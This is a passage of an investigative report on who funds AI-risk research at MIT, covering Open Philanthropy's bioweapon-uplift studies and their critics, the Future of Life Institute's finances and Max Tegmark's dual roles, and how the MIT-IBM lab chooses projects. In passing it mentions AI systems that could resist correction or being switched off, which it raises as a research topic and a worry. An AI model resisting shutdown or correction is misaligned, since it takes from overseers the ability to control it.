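The hackathon compared a model with safeguards to a model without them. This shows how removing the safeguards changes the answers, but not whether the model makes an attack easier. Testing that requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only a search engine, and neither 2023 paper included a search-engine group.

In November 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, made this the centre of a long attack on the evidence. *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several AI researchers shared the post. 1a3orn had followed the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The blogger was looking for evidence that language models give people information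 they can't easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops would-be attackers. Many of the citations led back to the MIT class exercise, which tested neither claim.

1a3orn then added up Open Philanthropy's grants: about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which cited the class exercise in its own account of catastrophic risks. The blogger suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to find out the truth and accidentally paid for experiments that couldn't reveal it, or that it might have wanted research to cite in support of a policy it already favoured.

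In a public reply, one of the hackathon study's authors conceded that a group using search engines would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered including one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not establish that existing open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, saying its real claim was about future models, which would act as cheap expert tutors and not merely repeat what is in textbooks.

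That defence is reasonable as a forecast, but it makes the hackathon nearly irrelevant, because an experiment with Llama 2 mostly just illustrates an argument that depends on how good future models will be. The author largely accepted this, saying a demonstration made the point clearer to policymakers.

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, said that people who study biological weapons hold some evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so their public papers may look weaker than their private reasons. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secrets has to be beyond reproach in everything they do show. I think both are right, but outsiders still can't tell a researcher with good secret evidence from one who has misread it.

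The accusation about money is weaker than the one about method. An employee of another organisation that Open Philanthropy funds said that, to their knowledge, the funder had asked it to work on only one specific project in a year and a half. Open Philanthropy had also paid for work that challenged such warnings. It was a major funder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher argued that producing a weapon is a far bigger obstacle than knowing how to make one. Michael Montague, one of the sceptical experts Matsakis interviewed, worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, another large recipient of its funding.

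Still, a funder can affect a debate without dictating conclusions. If it pays both the people who run alarming experiments and the people who write policy, those experiments will get more attention than they deserve, even when everybody is sincere.

### Fellows in Washington

A few weeks before 1a3orn's review, Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writing that the funder was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

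The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that most of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute, which began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. The New American, a right-wing magazine, reported that Levine also denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

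Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert seems unfair, because Open Philanthropy had published the names, backgrounds and fields (AI or biosecurity) of the 15 fellows in its first class. The arrangement was also legal. The better objection is that a congressional office may not notice when its adviser, the think tank it consults and the laboratory behind the evidence all have the same funder. Politico's reporting doesn't show that any fellow promoted the MIT papers.

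### Did later tests support the warnings?

RAND, a large American think tank, ran the kind of comparison the MIT group had left out. Twelve teams each spent 80 hours planning a biological attack, some with AI and some with only the internet. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the results, published in 2024, showed no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, though twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. RAND had also received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, so the funder's money evidently did not guarantee an alarming result.

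*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and others, 2025) reviewed the published evidence and found that it did not support claims of an immediate danger from existing models. Peppin works for Cohere, which sells language models, and other contributors came from Mistral, which releases its models' weights. Strict rules on open models would hurt both companies. Casper, however, was a member of Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, which takes money from the same funder as Esvelt's MIT laboratory. The two laboratories published nearly opposite assessments.

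The review was soon out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of human experts on a test of practical virology. Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 that year because it could no longer rule out a serious biological risk. In Anthropic's own trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given PhD-level biologists little help, Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and Opus 4.5 came close to the company's threshold for even stricter safeguards.

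These companies also have a stake in the warnings. A warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it, and rules against open models would hurt their competitors. But safeguards cost them money and annoy legitimate biologists, so I doubt that the warnings are mainly marketing. A bigger problem is that the warnings are not all independent, because SecureBio built the virology test on which o3 did so well. The $37,000 award in 2025 paid for a further study of how human experts perform on that test when they work as a group.

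The best confirmation from outside this circle comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which reported in late 2025 that novices with AI were nearly five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a similar gap across eight sets of computer-based tasks, on which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

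In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. Biosecurity experts had told Matsakis two years earlier that hands-on skill would be the obstacle, and they seem to have been right about beginners using mid-2025 models.

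Beginners may be the wrong people to study, though. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the danger depends on whom the tools help most, and Anthropic's trials suggest that people with some training now gain a lot. Esvelt has continued to collect worrying conversations with chatbots, and Dance describes some of them in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Like the 2023 exercises, these conversations show what a model will tell someone who asks, but not how much the answers would help that person in a laboratory.

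## What connects the Future of Life Institute to MIT?

The main connection is Max Tegmark, who joined MIT in 2004, according to World Science Festival's *Max Tegmark*, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. MIT does not control FLI, and FLI's known payments to MIT researchers are small. Tegmark helps to run the funder, unlike Thompson and Esvelt, who took money from a foundation that other people ran. It therefore makes more sense to ask what FLI gains from having an MIT professor as its public face, and where Tegmark's laboratory gets its own money, than to ask whether FLI steers him.

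### The launch and the founders

FLI launched on May 24, 2014, in room 10-250, a large MIT lecture hall, where the actor Alan Alda moderated a panel on the benefits and risks of new technology. Two of the five panellists worked at MIT (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek spoke about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Andrew McAfee of the MIT Center for Digital Business spoke about automation and inequality. Two Harvard geneticists covered biology, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, covered long-term AI.

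Tallinn was one of the institute's five founding members, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). (Tallinn also helped to found CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University.) The other four were Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and Victoria Krakovna. The same five people make up the board today, as Future of Life Institute's *Our people* shows, and only Tegmark has an MIT post.

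Several other MIT professors lent FLI their names in its early years.

| Person | MIT post | Part in FLI | Vote on FLI's board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Physics professor, at MIT since 2004 | Co-founder, former president, now chair | Yes |
| Frank Wilczek | Physics professor, at MIT since 2000 | Launch speaker and adviser | No |
| Alan Guth | Physics professor, at MIT since 1980 | Adviser | No |
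| Erik Brynjolfsson | Management professor, 1990 to 2020 | Adviser | No |
| Andrew McAfee | Associate director of the Center for Digital Business in 2014 | Launch speaker | No |

Wilczek, Alda and the Harvard geneticist George Church sat on FLI's advisory board, which had no vote. Outsiders could easily mistake the advisers for members of a governing board, and FLI for a part of MIT. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute advertised the launch as an event of "the Future of Life Institute at MIT" and called all three board members. FLI's current list of its people doesn't include an advisory board.

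SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a speaker page for a Singapore conference on AI, still listed Tegmark as president of the Future of Life Institute in April 2025. He is now chair, and Aguirre is president and chief executive.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a Pennsylvania nonprofit. Its *Financial Statements*, the audited accounts for 2025, list eight connected organisations, including Future of Life Europe and the Windfall Trust but not MIT. The auditor would have had to list MIT if the university controlled FLI, but not if it only employed one of the directors and let FLI use a lecture hall.

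### Living off one gift

Elon Musk was FLI's first big donor. In January 2015, after FLI held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, he announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* reports that Open Philanthropy has given FLI about $1.9 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $500,000.

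In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a gift far larger than all of these. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift, which was in cryptocurrency, at $665.8 million, about 30 times what Coefficient Giving is known to have committed to AI work at MIT.

Most of that money soon left FLI's accounts. FLI made $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022 and ended the year with $11.6 million, according to its *2023 financial statement*. A large part probably went to foundations that FLI's leaders help to run, since one such foundation, the Lightcone Foundation, now pays nearly all of FLI's bills. Together, the grants and the year-end balance are about $280 million less than the gift's reported value. It is unclear how much of the difference FLI spent in 2021 and how much it lost when the tokens fell in price before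 it could sell them.

| Year | Total spending ($ million) | Grants to other charities | Received as investments or from Lightcone | Other donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 4.25 | 0.62 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 21.05 | 0.09 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 45.20 | 0.04 |

FLI's public summaries are harder to follow than its audits. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* listed 2024 spending of about $17 million, 49% of it grants, and income of $85,000 from individual and new donors. But its *Audited Financial Statements* show $21.1 million in contributions that year, nearly all received as investments. FLI evidently treats these as a withdrawal from its endowment and leaves them out of its donations. The audit also lists grants to charities as 42% of spending. Adding a separate line for "contracts and awards" brings the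 share to 49%, so FLI probably counted both as grants.

FLI lives on money it has already received, so it doesn't have to please new donors. The donations it received in 2025, about $37,000, would have covered roughly seven hours of that year's spending. Buterin can't pressure it either, since he gave the money unconditionally and FLI's directors don't need him to give more. FutureTech, by contrast, depends on its funders renewing their support.

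Whoever controls the endowment gains the power that donors lose. FLI held only $4.3 million at the end of 2025, enough for about five weeks, and Lightcone supplied 99% of that year's revenue. Aguirre sits on both boards. This arrangement protects FLI from an AI company that wants it to be quiet, and equally from sensible people who think one of its campaigns is a mistake. A charity that depends on thousands of small donors would at least notice if they stopped giving.

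### The money FLI refuses

FLI accepts no donations from Big Tech, AI companies or governments. The current version of FLI's *Finances* lists Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies whose donations FLI does not accept. Musk made his own donation several months before he helped found OpenAI.

The rule covers donations but not the directors' other interests. Krakovna has worked as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round, and he is also the only donor who FLI concedes has a say in its positions. In the earlier version of its finances page, FLI wrote that donors other than Tallinn do not influence its positions. FLI still says that no other donor has any influence, but it now softens the admission about Tallinn by explaining that he is only one of the board's five members and has to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the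 other four.

Little evidence suggests that these interests have softened FLI's campaigns. FLI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The ban would probably cost Anthropic's investors a lot of money, Tallinn included if he has kept his shares.

### Grants and fellowships at MIT

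FLI used Musk's donation to start a grants programme for AI safety research, which it describes as the first of its kind in academia. In 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 teams and kept $4 million for later, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 towards the 2015 awards, about a sixth of the total. Moskovitz and Tuna may therefore have partly funded research that credits a 2015 FLI grant.

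The clearest award to an MIT researcher came in the next round, in 2018, when FLI gave $2 million to 10 researchers, according to a 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist, received $150,000, enough to support a student or two for a few years, for a project called "Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation". He had spent much of his career building computer models of how people reason, so FLI chose an established researcher whose methods suited its purpose.

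Buterin's gift paid for $25 million in grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in 2021 and limited to work that reduces existential risk, directly or indirectly. Part of the money was for Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which FLI described as a way to bring more talent into its program areas. It planned to pay computer scientists as postdoctoral fellows for three years at institutions of their choice. By 2023 FLI had expanded the fellowships, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025).

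This kind of fellowship can influence a university without anyone there asking for it. FLI picks a young researcher who wants to work on existential risk, the researcher picks MIT, and an MIT professor gets a student or postdoc whose salary is already paid and whose subject is fixed. A professor with no strong interest in the subject might still accept because the help is free. Although FLI selects only the fellow, its choice could shift what a laboratory works on.

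Future of Life Institute funding doesn't seem to dictate conclusions. Stephen Casper of Hadfield-Menell's group held one of the institute's Buterin fellowships as a PhD student, and he also co-wrote the sceptical 2025 review of AI and biological weapons.

The known awards are far smaller than Coefficient Giving's $22.4 million. A proper total would require FLI's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* collects for 2014 to 2024. US charities must name most of the domestic organisations they give more than $5,000 to in a year, so the returns should list grants paid to MIT itself, but they may not list money that FLI pays directly to a fellow.

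### Who pays for Tegmark's laboratory?

Tegmark's group works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' inner workings. In a 2024 paper on how language models represent things like the days of the week, Engels and colleagues thanked five sources of support:

- Erik Otto, whom FLI presents as a "featured donor" on its finances page
- Jaan Tallinn, the FLI director
- the Rothberg Family Fund for Cognitive Science
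- a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation
- the same agency's institute for AI and physics, of which Tegmark is a member

Earlier papers from the group also credit the Foundational Questions Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded and where he has served as scientific director.

The Beneficial AI Foundation is even closer to FLI. "AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" (2023) acknowledges the foundation and MIT's physics department for funding Peter Park, then a postdoctoral fellow with Tegmark. FLI's auditors treat the foundation as a related organisation. At the end of 2025, the foundation owed FLI $163,034 for staff pay and other costs that FLI had covered for it.

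FLI's circle helps pay for Tegmark's laboratory, although FLI isn't named in any of these acknowledgements. They don't include amounts, and the federal government may well pay more than all the private donors together.

The order of events suggests that the donors followed Tegmark's interests. He was a cosmologist when he helped found FLI, and his research turned to machine learning in the following years. People who shared his worries about AI then gave him money to study the problem. The influence of funding is harder to judge for students. One who joins the laboratory to do physics may end up working on AI safety because the funding is there, though interpretability is now popular enough that many would choose it anyway.

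### Two sets of rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) is meant to protect FLI when a director has a possible conflict. The director must tell the board and may explain the facts, but must then leave the meeting while the others discuss the matter and vote. If they find a conflict, they decide whether the transaction is fair to FLI and the best it could reasonably get. Every year, directors must also sign a statement identifying outside organisations in which they hold a position and with which FLI has a relationship.

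This policy covers payments to a director's employer, so it would apply to a grant from FLI to MIT, and Tegmark would have to leave the room. Chita-Tegmark presumably would too, since the policy also covers the employers of close relatives and partners. Three people would then decide.

The policy is much looser about shared donors. A director who also holds a position at another nonprofit doesn't have a conflict merely because both organisations seek money from the same people. This seems to cover the donations from Otto and Tallinn to Tegmark's laboratory. The rule is practical because few people give large sums to AI safety and every organisation in the field asks them for money. It also means that nobody at FLI has to consider whether a donor might support either FLI or the laboratory to please Tegmark in his role at the other.

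MIT's rules on outside activities protect the time professors owe the university and the integrity of their research. Full-time faculty may spend about one day a week on outside professional work, which they must report each year. They must also disclose outside financial interests that could bias their research, so that MIT can decide whether to manage the conflict. They may not use MIT's name in a way that implies the university endorses an outside organisation.

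In 2025, FLI paid $333,185 in consulting fees to one of its directors and $470,826 in salary to another. The salary presumably went to Aguirre as chief executive, but the accounts don't identify the consultant. If the consultant was a professor, their university would normally expect to be told about the fees.

Neither set of rules covers campaigning well. A professor can chair an advocacy group one day a week, fill in every form correctly and still appear in newspapers as a neutral expert.

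### The Nya Dagbladet offer

In January 2023, Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered a $100,000 grant to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. FLI never paid the grant, but the offer caused controversy. Tegmark was FLI's president at the time, and his brother had written for the newspaper.

FLI replied that it had learned of Nya Dagbladet's views only when it looked into the applicant more closely, some months after making the offer, and that it then withdrew the offer. It condemned Nazism and denied any nepotism.

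The reply is plausible, since no money was paid. But FLI concedes that it offered $100,000 to a newspaper's foundation before learning the newspaper's views, which a few minutes of reading would have shown. FLI had given away more than $370 million the year before, and by its own account it was not checking basic facts early enough. It adopted its current conflict-of-interest policy 13 months after the story broke. That policy would require a director to disclose a possible grant to an organisation that employs a close relative, though a freelance writer might not count as employed.

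MIT had nothing to do with the offer, but Vice's headline mentioned it by describing FLI as a nonprofit run by an MIT professor. The association with MIT can help FLI, but it also means that MIT shares some of the embarrassment when FLI gets into trouble.

### The MIT title in FLI's campaigns

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed Max Tegmark's MIT email address as a contact for its grants programme. Tegmark's profile on FLI's website now describes his MIT research and directs all media requests and speaking invitations to FLI's press office.

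Tegmark used both titles when he advised the US Senate in October 2023. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, proposed five measures: independent audits and licences for highly capable AI systems; security standards and registration of large amounts of computing hardware; a federal AI regulator; legal liability for developers; and more federal money for safety research. He cited his MIT research as evidence that advanced AI is poorly understood, saying that he and his students could not yet reliably predict how the best systems would behave.

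That expertise was relevant and supports the claim that such systems are opaque. It is much weaker support for licensing, because whether licensing is the right response depends on economics, law and politics at least as much as on interpretability. The request for research money could also have benefited laboratories like Tegmark's, but professors routinely ask Congress for such funding, and the senators could see both titles at the top of the page.

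News headlines tend to mention only one of Tegmark's two affiliations, MIT and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) called him an "MIT expert" in its headline and reported on a talk in which he argued that nobody needs to build AI smarter than humans. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, covered his lobbying in Washington for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, a comparison he had used in his Senate statement three years earlier. *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* also mentions only MIT, introducing him as a professor doing AI research there, though few readers could miss his connection to FLI on its own website.

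Press coverage of the Pro-Human Declaration of March 2026 varied in whether it introduced Tegmark by his FLI or MIT role. FLI convened the project, and about 90 political, community and thought leaders met behind closed doors in New Orleans that January to settle the text, according to i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. According to several accounts, Tegmark invited them. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted him as FLI's founder and chair, while a TechCrunch article, preserved in poweredbyai.app's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* (2026), introduced him as an MIT physicist who had helped to organise the effort. Aguirre spoke for FLI in its own press release.

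*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) doesn't itself rely on MIT. By December 2026 it had 908 individual signatories, from Steve Bannon to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and 313 organisations. Its organisers do ask signatories for a role and employer to display beside their names, and prefer them to sign up with an institutional email address. These details help to catch fakes and also make the list more impressive, because a reader who has never heard of a signatory will probably have heard of the university.

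Its 33 principles cover much more than the existential risks that FLI's 2021 grants were for. Some would prohibit superintelligence for now and require off-switches, but others cover children's attachment to chatbots, privacy, monopolies and labels on AI-generated content. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, also announced an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million. FLI spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, more than it paid its staff.

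### Borrowed authority or academic freedom?

Critics of the overlap can point out that "MIT professor says" in a newspaper sounds like the verdict of a scientist with no stake in the outcome. Readers don't learn from it that Tegmark chairs a campaign group with a $46 million budget and settled views on what Congress should do. Whether to ban superintelligence or prosecute executives is a political judgement, and being a physics professor gives him no special authority to make it. Other MIT researchers disagree with FLI about which harms matter most, but they can't stop readers from thinking Tegmark speaks for MIT.

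The defence starts from the fact that Tegmark's title is accurate. He is an MIT professor who studies AI, and reporters need some way to identify him. American universities have long accepted that professors may speak and campaign as citizens. Under the usual terms, which the American Association of University Professors set out in 1940, the university shouldn't censor them, and they should make clear that they don't speak for it. If MIT approved some professors' causes and forbade others, it would be taking sides far more than it does now. It would also have to consider colleagues who sit on company boards or advise AI firms, whose outside interests are often worth more to them personally.

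The defence is the better argument about what MIT should permit. Nobody has shown that Tegmark broke a rule, that MIT endorsed FLI, or that FLI's money bought his opinions, which he held before FLI had any money. The critics are still right about the headlines, but these could be fixed with a few words naming both of his jobs, as Tegmark did for the Senate. FLI could insist on this more easily than MIT could, since FLI's press office arranges the interviews.

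## How does the IBM partnership decide what gets studied?

IBM and MIT choose the projects together, and each project needs a lead researcher from both sides. An MIT professor therefore can't use the partnership's money to study something that interests nobody at IBM. About a fifth of the projects active in 2020–21 dealt with risks such as bias, errors and attacks on AI models, and none was explicitly about loss of human control over AI.

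The partnership was called the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab until April 2026. IBM promised it $240 million over ten years. That is more than ten times Coefficient Giving's known commitments to AI work at MIT, although much of IBM's money pays IBM's own staff.

### The 2017 agreement

Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of engineering, negotiated for MIT. The two sides announced the lab in September 2017. According to Axios, the talks had begun only that summer. Chandrakasan and Dario Gil of IBM Research became the lab's chairs. Aude Oliva of MIT and David Cox of IBM became its directors and still run it.

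The announcement, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reposted, set out four research themes:

- AI algorithms, including ones that learn from less data and handle more than one narrow task
- the physics of AI, meaning new kinds of chips and the use of quantum computers
- applications in industry, especially health care and cybersecurity
- "shared prosperity", meaning AI's economic effects and how more people could benefit from it

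Chandrakasan said in MIT News' *3Q* that researchers would also look for ways to reduce bias in data and make AI systems behave ethically. So the lab's founders planned from the start to study some of AI's harms, though mostly under the last of the four headings.

The lab treats its awards as sponsored research rather than gifts, and MIT charges them full overhead, although Axios called the money both a donation and a grant. CIOL's *IBM and MIT team up for a new joint AI lab* reported that MIT and IBM jointly own the intellectual property and that IBM has an option to use it. Those terms are better than a sponsor usually gets. In return, the announcement promised that the lab's scientists would publish their work, and it encouraged professors and students to start companies based on their inventions.

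IBM promised an average of $24 million a year, but MIT receives only part of it. In its report on the lab for 2020–21, MIT reported total spending of $9.4 million, including $8.1 million for research in MIT's departments. That is about 5% of what industry paid MIT for sponsored work on campus that year. IBM presumably spent the rest on its own scientists, computers and offices, unless it spent less than its average that year.

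### From proposal to award

The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's 2026 *Call for Proposals* requires a professor who wants an award to first find a partner at IBM. Anyone without one can ask Kenney Ng, an IBM scientist who helps lead the lab's AI research, to suggest somebody. The partners then write five pages describing a year of work, with milestones, deliverables and a budget that the lab expects to be between $150,000 and $300,000. They had from May 4 to June 15 to apply. The lab promised decisions by August 17 for projects starting on September 1, and it expects to run two rounds a year.

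According to MIT, experts from MIT and IBM reviewed each proposal in 2020–21, and a steering committee with two members from each side discussed the proposals. The proposals were ranked before the chairs made the final decisions. MIT didn't explain what happened if the chairs disagreed. The 2026 rules don't mention a steering committee, but they require award winners to help review other proposals.

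The lab received more than 330 proposals in its first four years and funded 125, or about 38%. It hasn't published the ones it rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether proposals about risk were rejected more often than others.

The need for an IBM partner probably influences what gets studied more than the voting does, because professors must find a partner before the vote. Suppose one MIT professor wants to measure racial bias in lending and another wants to test whether AI models resist being switched off. IBM sells software to banks and employs several fairness specialists, so the first professor should find a partner easily. The second might find one too, but would have to persuade an IBM scientist to spend a year on a problem that few of the company's customers have. If nobody agreed, the idea would never become a proposal and there would be no record of it.

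Renewal has become more important over time. The first projects were one-year explorations, some of which Cox expected to grow into longer collaborations, according to Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs* (2018). By 2021 the lab also had multiyear projects, including two large ones on language and flexible reasoning. Recent application forms limit every award to a year. In 2025, researchers seeking renewal had to report their progress in a separate section of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Project Proposal* (2025). The 2026 form has no such section, but applicants must list the papers, patents and presentations from their earlier awards.

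A PhD takes about five years, so a student funded by the IBM partnership needs several renewals or another sponsor. Short awards also favour work that produces something within months. By comparison, Madry's grant from Open Philanthropy ran for three years, at about $477,000 a year.

### Companies that pay to join

In 2019 the lab began admitting other companies for a fee. The first four were Samsung, the medical device maker Boston Scientific, the construction technology firm Nexplore and the financial data provider Refinitiv. Cox wouldn't disclose their fees but thought the programme might eventually double the original $240 million, according to Xconomy's *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*. By 2021 the lab had raised only $30 million from seven members, an average of about $4.3 million each. Members by then included the bank Wells Fargo and the gas producer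 Woodside.

For this money, each member got one to five active research projects. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2021–2022 Annual Report* (2022), members could also "drive project direction" around their own use cases and data, license selected inventions, place their own staff on project teams and recruit MIT students.

The results were often useful to the companies and had little to do with AI risk. For one member that was losing customers, researchers ranked 175 marketing measures by how much each would help retain customers. For another, they built a forecasting system that they predicted would save more than $20 million a year in surplus stock.

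By 2024, members had helped fund more than 80 projects, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023–2024 Annual Report* (2025). If the lab counts these in its total of about 210, members helped fund more than a third of its projects. Most members used AI in their business and did not sell AI models, unlike some companies in the consortia that MIT set up later.

### What the money produced

By the time the Watson AI Lab ended in 2026, it had funded more than 210 projects involving over 150 MIT faculty members and 200 IBM researchers. MIT has a little over 1,000 professors, so the lab had paid for work by about one in seven of them. It had also supported more than 500 students and postdocs, and its projects had led to over 1,500 peer-reviewed papers. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* also lists 61 patent disclosures and 54 innovations that member companies put to use.

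The 1,500 papers amount to about 25 for each patent disclosure, so IBM let researchers publish a great deal. But many of those papers probably had other sponsors too, and nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write.

Dividing $240 million by 210 gives about $1.1 million a project. IBM paid at most this much for the average MIT project, because the $240 million also covers IBM's scientists and the lab funded more than 210 projects. The lab also closed over a year before the ten years were up, so IBM may not have spent everything. The real figure is probably much lower. In 2020–21 the lab had about 100 active projects, and MIT's departments spent an average of $81,000 on each that year.

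### How much of the research is about risk?

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022) names 79 active projects, the fullest list the lab has published. Most of the names are only two or three words long, so any classification of the projects based on them is rough.

| Subject | Examples | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to errors and attacks | "Quantifying Robustness", "Adversarial Learning" | 4 | 5% |
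| Safety and trust | "Certifiably Safe AI", "Requirements for Trust" | 4 | 5% |
| Fairness and bias | "Active Fairness", "Debiased Object Recognition" | 3 | 4% |
| Explanation of AI decisions | "Explainable Financial Forecasting" | 2 | 3% |
| Possibly risk | "Robust Optimization", "Malware Detection" | 4 | 5% |
| Everything else | "Sepsis Detection", "Artificial Synapses" | 62 | 78% |

Between 13 and 17 of the 79 projects (16% to 22%) were therefore about risk. If they cost as much as the others, MIT spent between $1.3 million and $1.7 million on them that year. FutureTech alone has received more than twice that much per year from Coefficient Giving, although much of its work isn't about risk.

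One of the robustness projects, led by Luca Daniel of MIT with Pin-Yu Chen and Sijia Liu of IBM, measured how much someone can alter an input before a neural network makes a mistake. For an input *x*, such as a photograph of a stop sign, methods of this kind calculate a radius *r* within which no change can affect the network's answer *f*:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* of size *r* or less.

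An ordinary test tries some attacks and may miss one that works, whereas this guarantee covers every change up to that size. The guarantee doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it covers only the kind of change the researchers chose to measure. Daniel's team wanted to warn the public about possible failures in self-driving cars, hiring and lending.

Irene Ko, a student who worked with Daniel and Chen, later studied a related method called randomized smoothing, which makes a network harder to attack by adding random noise to many copies of an input and taking the network's most common answer. Ko found that the method made networks less fair because it harmed their recognition of some categories more than others. A company that used it to protect a model could therefore make the model work less well for some of the people it is used to assess.

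Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT and Nathan Fulton of IBM worked on a project closer to the question of human control. They studied algorithms that write programs combining neural networks with explicit rules, so that an AI system can revise its assumptions when its surroundings change. For example, a guarantee that a car will stop in time may assume a dry road, so it fails if the car doesn't notice ice. The lab warned in its project description that automated decisions with less human supervision could have "disastrous consequences for society" without strong safety guarantees.

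People who fear loss of control have a different worry, that a capable system will pursue its own aims and resist correction. None of the 79 names refers to this risk. Neither do any of the titles in the lab's later lists of news and papers, though several are about unfair, toxic and overconfident models. The lab's leaders did not consider this risk urgent. They divided AI into narrow, broad and general, and chose to work on the broad kind. They described general AI as what science fiction had long imagined, and dismissed an estimate that general AI might be possible around 2050 as "little more than guesswork".

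However, a funder's choice of topics alone doesn't show how seriously it takes extinction risk, because the same mathematics could serve different purposes. Open Philanthropy paid Madry to study robustness because it was worried about advanced AI, while IBM paid Daniel to study it with cars and loans in mind.

The only item in the 2020–21 list that might count as misuse research is "Malware Detection". Two years later, Una-May O'Reilly of MIT and Masataro Asai of IBM were building an AI agent that attacks a simulated computer network as a human hacker would, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2022–2023 Annual Report* (2023). The agent was meant to help defenders find weaknesses, but the same skills would also help an attacker.

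The lab did study some of AI's effects on society. Neil Thompson of FutureTech, who was also one of the lab's researchers, co-wrote a study of more than 400 visual tasks that AI might take over from workers. It found that automating most of them was not yet worth the cost. Another project examined the causes of racial bias in American housing credit. Wells Fargo, a big mortgage lender, had been a member of the lab the year before. The lab's need for corporate money evidently didn't rule out every awkward subject, though studying a whole industry is less awkward than studying a paying member.

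### The 2026 lab

On April 29, 2026, IBM and MIT replaced the Watson AI Lab with the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. The new lab has three areas, each with a leader from IBM and a leader from MIT.

| Area | MIT leader | IBM leader | Examples of planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Jacob Andreas | Kenney Ng | Small, efficient language models and AI systems for businesses |
| Algorithms | Vinod Vaikuntanathan | Vasileios Kalantzis | The mathematics of machine learning, optimisation and simulation |
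| Quantum computing | Aram Harrow | Hanhee Paik | Quantum algorithms for chemistry, biology and materials science |

Chandrakasan, now MIT's provost, still chairs the lab for MIT, with Dan Huttenlocher, the dean of computing, as co-chair. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, chairs it for IBM. He replaced Gil, who left for the Department of Energy.

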